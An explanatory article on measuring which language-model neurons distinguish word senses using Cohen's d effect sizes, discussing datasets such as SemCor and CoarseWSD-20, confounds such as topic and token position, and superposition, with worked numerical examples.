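# Finding neurons that distinguish word senses with effect sizes in language models

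## Word senses, neurons and the question the method answers

Sense-selective neurons are units in a language model that respond differently to different meanings of the same written word. To find them, researchers run the model on sentences that use the word in one meaning and sentences that use it in another, then compare each neuron's output across the two groups. They measure the difference with an effect size, which is the gap between the two groups' averages relative to the variation within each group. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by what happens inside it.

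Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa introduced this use of effect sizes in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), as part of an argument that interpretability research had been mistaking polysemy, a property of words, for polysemanticity, a property of neurons.

### From a sentence to an activation

The word "bank" means a lender in "She repaid the loan at the bank" and a riverside in "They tied the canoe at the bank". A language model splits each sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The lookup depends only on spelling, so "bank" gets the same vector in both sentences. The model then has to use the surrounding words to distinguish the two senses.

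Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain an attention part and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions, so information about "loan" can reach the position of "bank". In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière (2025) traced how this develops in Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots from training. In the versions with 14 million and 410 million parameters, some attention heads (the separate units of the attention part) attended more to the disambiguating word as the model got better at telling meanings apart. Disabling those heads made the models worse at this, particularly the smaller one. In GPT-2 and similar models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so "loan" can affect "bank" only if it comes first. BERT processes the whole sentence at once, so "loan" can affect "bank" from either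 side.

The feed-forward block, which the literature also calls the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then works on each position separately. Call the vector that reaches the block at "bank" *h*. The block contains thousands of neurons, and neuron *i* turns *h* into a single number, its activation:

*aᵢ* = φ(*wᵢ* · *h* + *bᵢ*)

Training sets the weights *wᵢ*, and the product *wᵢ* · *h* is large when *h* resembles the pattern in those weights. The constant *bᵢ* shifts the result up or down, and φ is a fixed function that lets positive values through and maps most negative ones to about zero. The block multiplies each neuron's output vector by its activation, sums the results and adds the total to the vector at "bank", which then passes to the next layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this running total as a shared channel that every component reads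 from and writes to. In some newer models, including LLaMA-2, each neuron multiplies two such terms together but still yields one number per token. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers of 3,072 neurons, so it produces 36,864 activations for each token.

One reason to look at single neurons rather than arbitrary combinations of them is that the curve φ acts on each neuron's number separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this gives training an incentive to align meaningful properties with single neurons, though they stress that the alignment often fails to appear.

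A neuron can be active at "bank" for quite different reasons. The activations below are invented, but they show the possibilities.

| What the neuron responds to | "bank" (loan) | "bank" (canoe) | "lender" | "shore" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "bank" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The financial meaning | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both the word and its financial meaning | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Two concepts, lending and riversides | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

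The neuron for the word "bank" and the neuron for two concepts behave identically on sentences that contain "bank". They behave differently only on sentences that contain "lender" or "shore".

### Polysemous words and polysemantic neurons

A polysemous word has more than one sense, and each sense is a distinct meaning listed in a dictionary. This research usually uses WordNet, a database of English that gives every sense its own entry. Linguists often reserve "polysemy" for related senses, such as "chicken" for the animal and its meat, and use "homonyms" for unrelated ones, such as "bank" for the side of a river and a place that holds money. The work on neurons uses "polysemous" for both.

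Researchers disagree about how real the dictionary's divisions between senses are. Most words have several meanings, and Trott and Bergen (2023), in *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, describe two accounts of how people hold them in mind, either as discrete entries or as something continuous with no separate senses. A method that compares two groups of sentences has to treat senses as separate, as a dictionary does. This causes little trouble for "bank", but it could cause a good deal for two senses that shade into each other, because the sorting of sentences into groups is then open to doubt.

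A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Elhage and colleagues say that neurons with a single clean meaning seem rare in large language models. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition than most. They call a neuron polysemantic if its activation is large for two distinct concepts and intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour on both. A measurement that only records which neurons fire tests the first condition but not the second.

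The definition also depends heavily on what counts as a "concept", which makes the two terms harder to separate. Barez and colleagues use the example of "bank", which can mean a financial institution or a riverside, and each of those is a concept. A neuron that fires at "bank" in both senses would then seem to be polysemantic. But they define a concept as any distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and the spelling "bank" arguably fits that description too. It arguably also fits Elhage and colleagues' working definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. If word identity counts, then a neuron that fires at every "bank" and nowhere else responds to exactly one thing, which is an ambiguous word.

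### What superposition claims

Superposition is the best-known explanation of why a neuron would respond to unrelated concepts. A block with *n* neurons produces *n* numbers, and a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions. If every concept needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, the block could represent at most *n* concepts. The superposition hypothesis is that models represent more by letting the directions overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*, which makes this plausible. The overlap causes interference, so when one concept is active, the readings for overlapping concepts shift too. Interference stays low if the concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping concepts then seldom occur together.

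"Toy Models of Superposition" describes small networks trained on artificial data to test whether networks represent more features than they have dimensions. One network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so (for vectors of length 1) a feature at full strength produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. The false reading on each of the two far corners is −0.81, which the network removes by setting negative values to zero.

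Lending and riversides rarely occur in the same sentence, so a network could use the same neurons for both with little risk of confusing them. If it did, one neuron might well fire at both "lender" and "shore".

Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear what carries over from their toy models to real networks. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites some evidence from experiments on language models by Gurnee and colleagues, in which early layers tended to hold many features in superposition, while middle layers included neurons dedicated to single high-level features.

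A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one possible explanation for it. The essay lists three others: features that are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons, features that the network stores non-linearly, and compositional representations without features. As an example of the first, two concepts can lie along the diagonals between two neurons' axes. The concepts are perpendicular and do not outnumber the neurons, so there is no superposition, yet each neuron contributes to both with a weight of magnitude 0.71. Polysemanticity can also arise by chance. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* reports a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random initial weights can leave some features sharing a neuron even when there are more neurons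 than features.

### Why shared neurons are ambiguous evidence

Counting the neurons that are active for both senses of a word doesn't measure how much superposition a model contains, because the count could be the same with heavy superposition or none. For example, 300 neurons might be active at "bank" in both the loan sentence and the canoe sentence. Each could be compressing two unrelated concepts, but some may respond only to the word "bank" in any sense, and others to any singular noun after "the" or to almost every token.

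Ait Hou and Hwa call this a lexical confound. They claim that it accounts for a substantial part of what current metrics measure as polysemanticity, based on comparisons of sentence pairs that share a word, a meaning, both or neither. They do not deny that superposition exists, but they argue that nobody can measure it from overlapping neurons without first removing the overlap that comes from the word form.

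Within that argument, the effect size measures only how far apart one neuron's activations are for the two senses of one word. In the invented table, it would be large for the neuron for the financial meaning, and perhaps for the mixed neuron, depending on how much the activations vary from sentence to sentence. It would be about zero for both the neuron for the word and the neuron for two concepts. A small effect size is therefore evidence that a neuron does not distinguish the senses, at least in the sentences tested, but it does not show why. To conclude that such a neuron merely recognises the word, one also needs its activations on other words.

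### Earlier work

Researchers studied how networks store word senses before the transformer methods appeared. Earlier systems gave each word one fixed vector, whatever the sentence. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues showed that such a vector holds the word's several senses in linear superposition, roughly as a weighted sum. They recovered approximations of the separate senses with sparse coding, which rewrites a vector as a combination of a few items from a larger set. Their work concerns how senses overlap within one word's vector and does not examine single neurons.

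Transformers compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that vectors for the same word in different contexts are more alike than vectors for different words, though much less so in the upper layers. Yet a single fixed vector per word explained under 5% of the variance on average, in every layer of the three models he examined. Contexts differ in many ways besides the sense of one word, so these results do not isolate the effect of sense. *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (Wiedemann et al., 2019) examined senses directly and reported that BERT places the occurrences of an ambiguous word in distinct regions according to sense, while ELMo, an older model, does not. Together, the two studies suggest that vectors group first by word and, in some models, then by sense. Both studied whole vectors, so they do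 not show whether a difference between two vectors is concentrated in a handful of neurons or spread across thousands.

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, scored each neuron as a classifier of WordNet senses. Ait Hou and Hwa, who do not cite that work, score each neuron by the standardised difference between its average activations for two senses. They call this score the Sense Selectivity Index (SSI).

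Their paper is a preprint from April 2026, with no known peer-reviewed version, independent replication or published critique as of October. They repeated the comparison of shared words and shared meanings on Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns, in three models, but this did not test the labels on individual neurons.

Applied to one word, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect sentences that use the word in one sense and sentences that use it in another.
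2. Run the model on all of them and record every neuron's activation at the word.
3. For each neuron, compute the effect size between the two groups of activations.
4. Label the neuron sense-selective if the effect is large, or sense-blind if the effect is small and the neuron is active.
5. Test the labels, for instance by trying to predict the sense from the labelled neurons alone, or by disabling them and seeing what the model gets wrong.

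## Choosing the words and sentences and recording activations

An effect size compares two groups of activations, so any systematic difference between the two groups of sentences can produce a large one, even if the difference is unrelated to meaning. If the riverside sentences come mostly from novels and the lending sentences from newspapers, a neuron that responds to fiction will appear to distinguish the senses of "bank". The choice of token also matters, because GPT-2 and similar models process text from left to right. The clue to the sense may come only after the word, and activations recorded at the word can't reflect it.

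### SemCor and its sense tags

To sort sentences by sense, researchers need text in which each word's sense is already marked. Ait Hou and Hwa used SemCor, a corpus from Princeton University in which annotators labelled words with their WordNet senses. WordNet's basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that stand for one concept, and a word with several senses belongs to several synsets. Version 3.0 has 117,659 synsets for 147,306 words, according to *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues, 2020).

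Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli (2017), in *Word Sense Disambiguation*, describe SemCor as the largest corpus with manual WordNet tags that they know of. It is still thin once one divides it by sense. They count 226,036 tags spread over 33,362 senses, which is about seven tags per sense, and common senses take far more than their share. (Ait Hou and Hwa give 88,334 tagged tokens for the same 37,176 sentences. The smaller figure may cover only some parts of speech.)

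The tags also contain errors. Loureiro and colleagues cite estimates that people pick the right WordNet sense about 80% of the time when the senses are fine-grained, and about 90% when they are coarse. For example, two of the eight senses of the noun "star" in WordNet 3.1 are celestial bodies that differ mainly in whether they are visible from Earth at night. Some errors may also come from version changes, since the tags in SemCor 3.0 were converted automatically from WordNet 1.6, according to Sketch Engine's *SemCor* page.

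Wrong tags make measured effect sizes smaller. Suppose a neuron's true effect size is 2, and 10% of the sentences in each group belong in the other. The gap between the averages shrinks by a fifth and the misplaced sentences add to the variation within each group, so the measured effect size falls to about 1.4.

### From 494 candidate words to 407

Ait Hou and Hwa began with 494 nouns and verbs that had at least two senses with eight or more sentences each. They then cleaned the data in three steps:

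1. They removed 31 very common verbs, such as "be", "have", "make" and "get", because WordNet's senses for these verbs reflect grammar more than meaning.
2. Where a sentence appeared under several of the chosen words, they kept it only under the first. This affected 3,591 sentences.
3. They dropped sentences shorter than 30 characters, which were typically fragments or captions.

That left 407 words with at least five sentences for each of two senses. Each sense has 5 to 15 sentences, with a mean of 10.3, so a typical word has about 20 sentences and the whole set has roughly 8,400. With so few sentences per word, some neurons could be labeled by chance.

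The second step seems more useful for the paper's comparisons between sentence pairs than for its effect sizes. A sentence that contains both "bank" and "light" gives separate activations at each word, so it could be used for both without mixing up the measurements. Removing it takes away a sentence that the later word might have needed. If all 31 common verbs were among the 494 candidates, 56 other words also dropped out, presumably because most of them had too few sentences left.

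The final list contains 251 verbs (62%) and 156 nouns, although nearly every example in this literature is a noun. The procedure compares only two senses of each word, so it could miss a neuron that responds alike to those two but distinguishes a third.

Ait Hou and Hwa wanted the two senses to be clearly different, so they required a Wu-Palmer similarity below 0.50. This measure uses WordNet's hierarchy, in which each synset sits under a more general one, up to a single category at the top. For two senses *A* and *B*, one finds the most specific category that contains both, *C*, and compares its depth with theirs:

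similarity = 2 × depth(*C*) / (depth(*A*) + depth(*B*))

Two breeds of dog might both be at depth 8 and share a category at depth 7, which gives a similarity of 14/16, or 0.88. If two senses are at depths 8 and 6 and share only the top category, at depth 1, their similarity is 2/14, or 0.14.

The 407 pairs have similarities from 0.10 to 0.22, with a mean of 0.16, so all are well below the limit. Ait Hou and Hwa report that moving the limit anywhere between 0.35 and 0.65 leaves their main ordering of conditions unchanged, but this is weak evidence of robustness because even a limit of 0.35 would keep every pair. The similarities are also surprisingly low for a list of mostly verbs. WordNet's verb hierarchies are mostly shallow, yet a pair that shares only the top category needs depths that add up to at least nine to score 0.22 or less.

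A low score doesn't guarantee that two senses are unrelated either. "Chicken" the animal and "chicken" the meat are related, but WordNet puts one under living things and the other under food. Closely related senses are often far apart in its hierarchy, so some of the 407 words may well have senses that overlap in meaning.

### Which token to record

Some words consist of several tokens, called subwords. Ait Hou and Hwa recorded every neuron's activation at the last subword of the target word, which in a left-to-right model is the first position where the whole word is available. Rivière and Loureiro and colleagues instead averaged over the subwords. Averaging is reasonable for comparing whole vectors but less suitable for single neurons, because it includes positions where the model has processed only part of the word.

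In many sentences, even the last subword comes before the words that show which meaning is intended. In "The bank was steep" and "The bank was solvent", GPT-2 has processed only "The" and "bank" when it computes its activations at "bank". All 36,864 neuron activations there are therefore identical in the two sentences, even if the model distinguishes the two meanings a few words later.

In a real set of sentences, some clues to the sense come before the word and some come after it, and the late ones reduce the effect size in two ways. Suppose a neuron's activation at "bank" averages 3 when earlier words indicate a lender, 0 when they indicate a riverside, and 1.5 when they leave the sense open, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. If every sentence has an early clue, the effect size is 3. If half the sentences in each group have only a late clue, the averages become 2.25 and 0.75,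 which halves the gap to 1.5. The standard deviation within each group rises to 1.25 because each group now mixes two kinds of sentence. The effect size falls to 1.2, and the neuron would no longer count as sense-selective, even though it distinguishes the senses whenever earlier words indicate which one is meant.

This biases the results towards Ait Hou and Hwa's conclusion, because late clues make neurons look as if they respond to the word form alone.

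In a model that processes text from left to right, activations recorded at a verb probably reflect its sense less well than those recorded at a noun, because English verbs usually come before their objects and the object often settles the sense, as in "broke the promise" and "broke the glass". Rivière tested Pythia, which is such a model, on RAW-C, a dataset by Trott and Bergen in which each ambiguous word appears in four short sentences, two for each sense. The clue to the sense comes before the nouns ("marinated lamb", "friendly lamb") but after the verbs, so Rivière used only the nouns, keeping 504 of the 672 sentence pairs. Ait Hou and Hwa kept their 251 verbs and recorded activations from GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA-2 at the verb itself.

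Ait Hou and Hwa found that, averaged over the twelve layers, about 0.7% of BERT's neurons and about 0.8% of GPT-2's pass the threshold for sense selectivity, even though BERT uses both sides of the sentence and GPT-2 uses only the words before the target. The models also differ in their training, so clues that come after the target word may still lower GPT-2's count, but the comparison suggests that they are not the main reason so few neurons pass.

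An easy way to find out how much the problem matters is to cut each sentence off after the target word, ask a reader which sense the word has, and recompute the effect sizes using only the sentences the reader gets right. This shrinks the sample, and SemCor has barely enough sentences to begin with.

Suau and colleagues took each neuron's maximum activation across the whole sentence instead of choosing a token, mainly so that sentences of different lengths would each give one number. Their dataset, OneSec, provided between 100 and 1,000 sentences for each side of a comparison, far more text than SemCor offers. For 297 of their concepts, the sentences on both sides contained the same word in different senses.

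A neuron's maximum activation over the sentence can reflect a clue that comes after "bank", such as "steep", because the neuron may fire at that word or later. But the maximum may have nothing to do with "bank". A neuron that fires at every "canoe" would score well on the riverside sense if enough sentences with that sense mention canoes. Longer sentences also give a neuron more chances to reach a high value, so a difference in length between the groups could be mistaken for a difference in sense.

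Even with this more generous measurement, few concepts had a neuron that met the strict threshold Suau and colleagues chose. The smallest GPT-2 had one for only 4 of the 297 concepts, and the smaller BERT had one for 17. BERT may do better because it uses the words on both sides of each word, but taking the maximum already lets GPT-2 use late words, so there may be another reason.

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used a fixed prompt instead. Their test, PS-Eval, gives the sentence as context and then repeats the target word, and they record activations at the repetition. By then GPT-2 has processed the whole sentence, including "was steep". They used only words that GPT-2 encodes as a single token, so they didn't have to choose which subword to record. PS-Eval has 1,112 pairs of contexts.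 The target word has the same meaning in both contexts in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the rest. In one pair for "space", one context is about astronauts in outer space and the other is about the gap between someone's teeth.

Minegishi and colleagues designed the format for sparse autoencoders, but it would work for neurons too. One could append the target word in the same way to each SemCor sentence and check whether neurons that had not seemed to distinguish the senses now do. But ordinary text doesn't usually repeat a word this way. Some neurons may respond to the repetition itself, and a neuron that distinguishes the senses in this format might not do so when the word first occurs, so it makes more sense to run both measurements than to choose one.

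### Senses that come with their own topics

Even when the clue is in the right place, the two groups of sentences can differ in ways unrelated to the target word. The most serious difference is probably in which documents the sentences come from.

In *One Sense Per Discourse*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) noticed that a word with several senses tends to keep one of them throughout a text. To test this, they showed five judges pairs of encyclopedia lines that used the same ambiguous noun. In 51 of the 54 pairs whose lines came from the same article, most judges thought the noun had the same sense both times. One author then checked the Brown Corpus and found the same sense in 102 of 106 pairs, or 96%.

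The second result applies directly to SemCor, because its 352 texts all come from the Brown Corpus. The result is based on only five nouns and one person's judgement, and the tendency doesn't hold consistently for WordNet's finer distinctions. But for the clearly different senses that Ait Hou and Hwa wanted, it means that a document rarely supplies sentences for both groups. If a sense has ten sentences, several could easily come from one essay, with its own subject, style and tense, and none of the three cleaning steps prevents this.

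A neuron that responds to that essay's subject would then have a high effect size, and the label "sense-selective" would be misleading. Sentences from the same document also tend to resemble each other, so ten sentences from two essays are less informative than one sentence from each of ten essays.

If the corpus is large enough, the simplest remedy is to take at most one sentence per sense from each document. Otherwise, one can compute the effect size on some documents and check it on others. It also helps to compare two documents that use the word in the *same* sense. If a neuron separates these documents about as strongly as it separates the two senses, differences between documents are a likely explanation for the apparent sense effect.

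Differences in topic between the two groups of sentences are harder to remove than differences in source document, because readers often use the topic to work out the sense. Sentences that use "bank" to mean a riverside will be about rivers whichever books they come from. A useful check is to record the same neuron at a different noun in the same sentences. If the neuron separates the two groups just as well at "morning" or "woman" as it does at "bank", it is probably responding to the topic of the sentence.

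Sentences like those in RAW-C are matched more closely. "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb" differ in only one word, and they have the same length, grammar and target word position. RAW-C has just two sentences per sense, too few to estimate the variation within each sense, so calculating effect sizes would require writing more. The added sentences would need a variety of clue words, because otherwise a neuron that merely carries over "marinated" from the previous position would look selective for the meat sense.

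Rivière's tests also show that the sentence template can affect the results. Rivière moved the clue further from the noun by inserting "kind of" between them, and in other sentences used a verb as the clue ("polished the case", "filed the case"). In the smallest Pythia model, some of the mechanisms that helped to tell meanings apart were highly sensitive to such changes, while several attention heads in the 410-million-parameter model kept working well. An effect size from one sentence pattern may therefore be a poor guide to how a neuron behaves in others.

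### Form, grammar, position and tokens

Four smaller differences are easier to deal with. Most of the tests below hold the sense fixed and vary the suspected cause. If the neuron's activation changes, the suspected cause affects it.

| Difference | How it could pass for a sense difference | How to balance it | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflected form | One sense occurs mostly in the plural or the past tense | Use a single written form | Compare "bank" and "banks" within one sense |
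| Part of speech | One group has mostly nouns, the other mostly verbs | Treat the noun and the verb as separate words | Check whether the neuron separates nouns from verbs in general |
| Position | One sense tends to open the sentence | Match positions, or add neutral text in front | Correlate activation with position within one sense |
| Tokenisation | One sense often has a capital letter or splits into more pieces | Keep only occurrences with identical tokens | Compare capitalised and lower-case uses within one sense |

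Ait Hou and Hwa handle part of speech well. They list thirteen words, such as "brush", once as a noun and once as a verb, with a separate pair of senses for each. Two senses of a word can still differ in subtler grammar. The animal sense of "chicken" often follows "a" and the meat sense usually doesn't, so a neuron that responds to a preceding "a" could seem to distinguish the two senses.

Inflection is a bigger concern because many of the words are verbs. SemCor groups words by lemma, the dictionary form, so the sentences for "strike" can include "struck" and "striking". These forms have different tokens, so they enter the model as different vectors. If a tokenizer splits off an ending such as "-ing", the last subword is the ending, and the recorded neuron may respond mainly to that.

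Ait Hou and Hwa report no significant relation between position and their measure of how much overlap comes from shared words. This is reassuring for that measure, but the measure averages over many sentence pairs, which can hide many individual neurons that respond to position.

### CoarseWSD-20

SemCor is too small to support many of these remedies at once. CoarseWSD-20, which Loureiro and colleagues built to test BERT, has many more sentences for far fewer words. It covers 20 nouns, each with two to five senses taken from Wikipedia. When a Wikipedia sentence links "crane" to the article on the bird, the link labels the sense. Two computational linguists chose the words and discarded senses that people would find hard to tell apart.

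These coarse senses are easy to tell apart. Loureiro and colleagues had annotators label 1,000 of the sentences, 50 for each word, and the annotators' accuracy was at least 96% for every word except "bass" (90%) and "club" (86%). Fewer sentences should therefore be assigned the wrong sense than with WordNet's finer senses.

The dataset is split into training and test sets. The split matters for training a classifier but not for computing effect sizes, so the counts below combine both sets.

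| Word | More frequent sense | Sentences | Less frequent sense | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crane | machine | 292 | bird | 237 |
| java | island | 3,821 | programming language | 2,612 |
| apple | company | 2,100 | fruit | 1,290 |
| digit | numeral | 80 | finger or toe | 30 |
| bank | financial institution | 1,494 | riverside | 68 |
| pitcher | baseball player | 9,209 | container | 31 |

Twelve of the twenty words have at least 100 sentences for each of two senses. The sense with the fewest, "deck" as part of a building, has 25, still more than any sense in Ait Hou and Hwa's SemCor set. Hand-tagged sentences are scarcer. Loureiro and colleagues searched SemCor and five standard evaluation datasets for the same 20 words and found enough sentences for only seven. "Bank" had 34 sentences for one sense and 14 for the other, and "pitcher" had 15 and 2.

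The senses of words like "bank" occur at unequal rates in ordinary text, and collecting more of it does not correct the imbalance. Gale and colleagues had the same problem with Canadian parliamentary records, where "bank" hardly ever means a riverside. A researcher can balance the senses by drawing 68 sentences for each sense of "bank". Repeating the draw several times would show how much the effect sizes depend on which sentences are drawn.

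CoarseWSD-20 probably reduces the document problem, because Wikipedia's editors usually link a term only once per article, so the sentences should come from many different articles. It doesn't control for topic, since the riverside sentences still come largely from articles about rivers and towns. It also doesn't ensure that the clue comes before the target word.

Loureiro and colleagues also converted all the text to lower case, so a neuron can't use the capital letter to distinguish Apple the company from the fruit. Their version of BERT ignores case anyway, but GPT-2 and Pythia treat "Apple" and "apple" as different tokens, and a lower-case company name is unusual input for them.

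Ait Hou and Hwa used this dataset to repeat their overlap comparison and to test how well groups of neurons predict the sense. For the labels, its main limitation is that all 20 words are nouns with clearly distinct senses. It can show whether the effect sizes for "crane" or "spring" hold up with hundreds of sentences, but it can't test the 251 verbs, where late clues and varied inflections give the most reason for doubt.

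## Computing the effect size for each neuron

For every neuron and every word, the recordings give two lists of activations, one for each sense. Ait Hou and Hwa turn each pair of lists into a single number that measures how far apart the two lists are. For the smallest GPT-2 alone, their 407 words give about 15 million pairs.

The effect size for each neuron is based on Cohen's *d*, which psychologists use to compare differences measured on different scales. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the example of one study with a 7-point scale and another with a 9-point scale. Neurons also differ in scale, with some varying by several units from sentence to sentence and others by a few hundredths. A difference of 0.5 between two averages could therefore be trivial for one neuron and enormous for another.

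### The formula

Suppose there are *n* sentences for sense A and *m* for sense B. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the neuron's two averages, divided by the pooled standard deviation *s*:

*d* = (average for A − average for B) / *s*

*s* = √( ((*n* − 1) × *u* + (*m* − 1) × *v*) / (*n* + *m* − 2) )

Here *u* and *v* are the variances of the neuron's activations within sense A and sense B. Each variance is the sum of the squared distances between the activations and their group's average, divided by one less than the number of sentences in that group. Pooling combines the two variances, giving more weight to the group with more sentences.

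The divisor *n* + *m* − 2 is the number of degrees of freedom. It is two less than the number of sentences because the calculation estimates two averages from the same data. The differences from a group's average always add up to zero, so in a group of five sentences, four of the differences determine the fifth. Dividing by the full number of sentences would underestimate the spread and make *d* too large.

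The Sense Selectivity Index is the absolute value of this quantity, SSI = |*d*|.

### Three neurons worked by hand

The activations below are invented, with five sentences per sense.

| | Sense A | Sense B | Gap between averages | Pooled standard deviation | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.9, 2.3, 2.1, 2.6, 2.1 | 0.9, 1.3, 1.1, 1.6, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 3.78 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.7, 2.7, 1.7, 4.2, 1.7 | −0.3, 1.7, 0.7, 3.2, 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
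| Neuron 3 | 1.9, 2.3, 2.1, 2.6, 2.1 | 1.8, 2.2, 2.0, 2.5, 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

For neuron 1, the average is 2.2 for sense A and 1.2 for sense B. The differences from the average within sense A are −0.3, 0.1, −0.1, 0.4 and −0.1. Their squares add up to 0.28, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.07. Sense B has the same variance because each of its values is 1.0 lower. The pooled variance is (4 × 0.07 + 4 × 0.07) / 8 = 0.07, its square root is 0.2646, and *d* is 1.0 / 0.2646 = 3.78.

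Neuron 2 has the same averages, but its activations vary five times as much, so its *d* is a fifth as large. Neuron 3's activations vary as little as neuron 1's, but its averages are only 0.1 apart. Under Ait Hou and Hwa's cut-offs of 2 and 0.5, neuron 1 would count as sense-selective, neuron 3 as sense-blind (if it is active enough) and neuron 2 as neither.

(A GPT-2 neuron couldn't actually output −0.3, because that model's φ never goes below about −0.17. Adding 1 to all ten of neuron 2's activations would fix this and leave *d* unchanged.)

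Neuron 2 could still be useful to the model. If seven neurons each had the same gap and spread as neuron 2, and varied independently from sentence to sentence, their sum would have a *d* of 2. A model could therefore distinguish the two senses quite well even if no neuron passes the cut-off.

### Which sense the neuron prefers

Taking the absolute value discards the sign of *d*, which shows which sense has the higher average. A neuron with a *d* of 3 for lenders over riversides and one with a *d* of −3 both have an SSI of 3. Counting selective neurons doesn't require the sign, but disabling only the neurons for one sense does. Ait Hou and Hwa do this in one experiment, with separate groups for sense A and sense B. They presumably assigned neurons to groups by comparing the two averages, though the paper gives no rule.

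The sign also helps detect noise. If a neuron has a *d* of 2.2 in one half of the sentences and −2.2 in the other, its SSI is 2.2 in both, so contradictory results look like a successful replication. Absolute values also can't cancel out, so a neuron with no real preference still has an average SSI above zero, about 0.37 for normal data with ten sentences per sense. Keeping the signed value and dropping the sign only at the end is safer.

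Even the signed value of *d* doesn't show whether a neuron is silent for one of the senses. Neuron 1 averages 2.2 for sense A and 1.2 for sense B, so it is active for both. If every activation were 1.2 lower, its average for sense B would be 0, but *d* would be the same. A "sense-selective" neuron is therefore one whose activation differs between the senses, even if it fires for both.

### Small samples and the *t* statistic

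Cohen's *d* overestimates the true effect on average, especially in small samples. The usual remedy, Hedges's correction, multiplies *d* by a factor that depends on the total number of sentences *N*:

corrected *d* = *d* × (1 − 3 / (4*N* − 9))

With ten sentences in total, the factor is 1 − 3/31, or 0.903. It reduces neuron 1's *d* from 3.78 to 3.41, neuron 2's from 0.76 to 0.68 and neuron 3's from 0.38 to 0.34. Lakens recommends reporting the corrected value, since it is just as easy to calculate.

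Ait Hou and Hwa's formula omits the correction. A typical word in their data has about 20 sentences, which gives a correction factor of 0.958, so a neuron would need an uncorrected *d* of 2.09 to have a corrected value of 2. With five sentences per sense, it would need 2.21. Without the correction, neurons reach the cut-off slightly more easily for words with few sentences, but this should change the label only for neurons near the cut-off. Random error is a bigger problem at these sample sizes, and the correction doesn't reduce it.

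Cohen's *d* is closely related to the *t* statistic, the basis of the standard test for whether two averages differ:

*t* = *d* / √(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

For neuron 1, *t* is 3.78 / √0.4, or 5.98. For a given *d*, *t* grows with the number of sentences. If neuron 3 kept its *d* of 0.38 over 1,000 sentences per sense, its *t* would be about 8.5. That would be very strong evidence that the averages differ, although the difference would be as small as before. Within one word, all neurons have the same *n* and *m*, so ranking them by |*t*| or by SSI gives the same order. The choice matters when comparing words, because neurons would pass a single cut-off on *t* more easily if the word had more sentences.

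### What an effect size means for single sentences

If a neuron's activations follow a normal distribution with the same spread for both senses, and its mean activation is higher for sense A, *d* can be converted into the probability that a randomly chosen sense-A sentence has a higher activation than a randomly chosen sense-B sentence. This probability is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *d*/√2, and Lakens calls it the common language effect size.

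The probability is 92% at a *d* of 2 and 64% at a *d* of 0.5, compared with 50% if there were no difference. If the neuron were used as a classifier, with a cut-off halfway between the two averages, it would put 60% of sentences in the right group at a *d* of 0.5. At a *d* of 2 it would get 84% right, so a neuron that only just counts as selective would misplace about one sentence in six.

### Where the effect size misleads

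These translations depend on the shape of the data, and neurons often depart from the normal shape because φ squashes negative inputs towards zero.

A neuron can have a large *d* even if its activations are all close to zero. GPT-2's φ turns an input of −3 into about −0.004 and an input of −4 into about −0.0001. If a neuron's inputs stay close to −3 in riverside sentences and close to −4 in lending sentences, the spread within each sense is tiny and the SSI can easily exceed 2. But the mean activations for the two senses differ by only about 0.004, so this neuron would have about 1/250 of neuron 1's effect if their output vectors were equally long. If all the activations are identical, the pooled standard deviation is zero and *d* is undefined.

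Ait Hou and Hwa require sense-blind neurons to have above-median activation but state no minimum for sense-selective ones, so some of the neurons they count as selective may barely activate. One could require a minimum difference in mean activation as well as a minimum *d*, or add a small constant to the pooled standard deviation.

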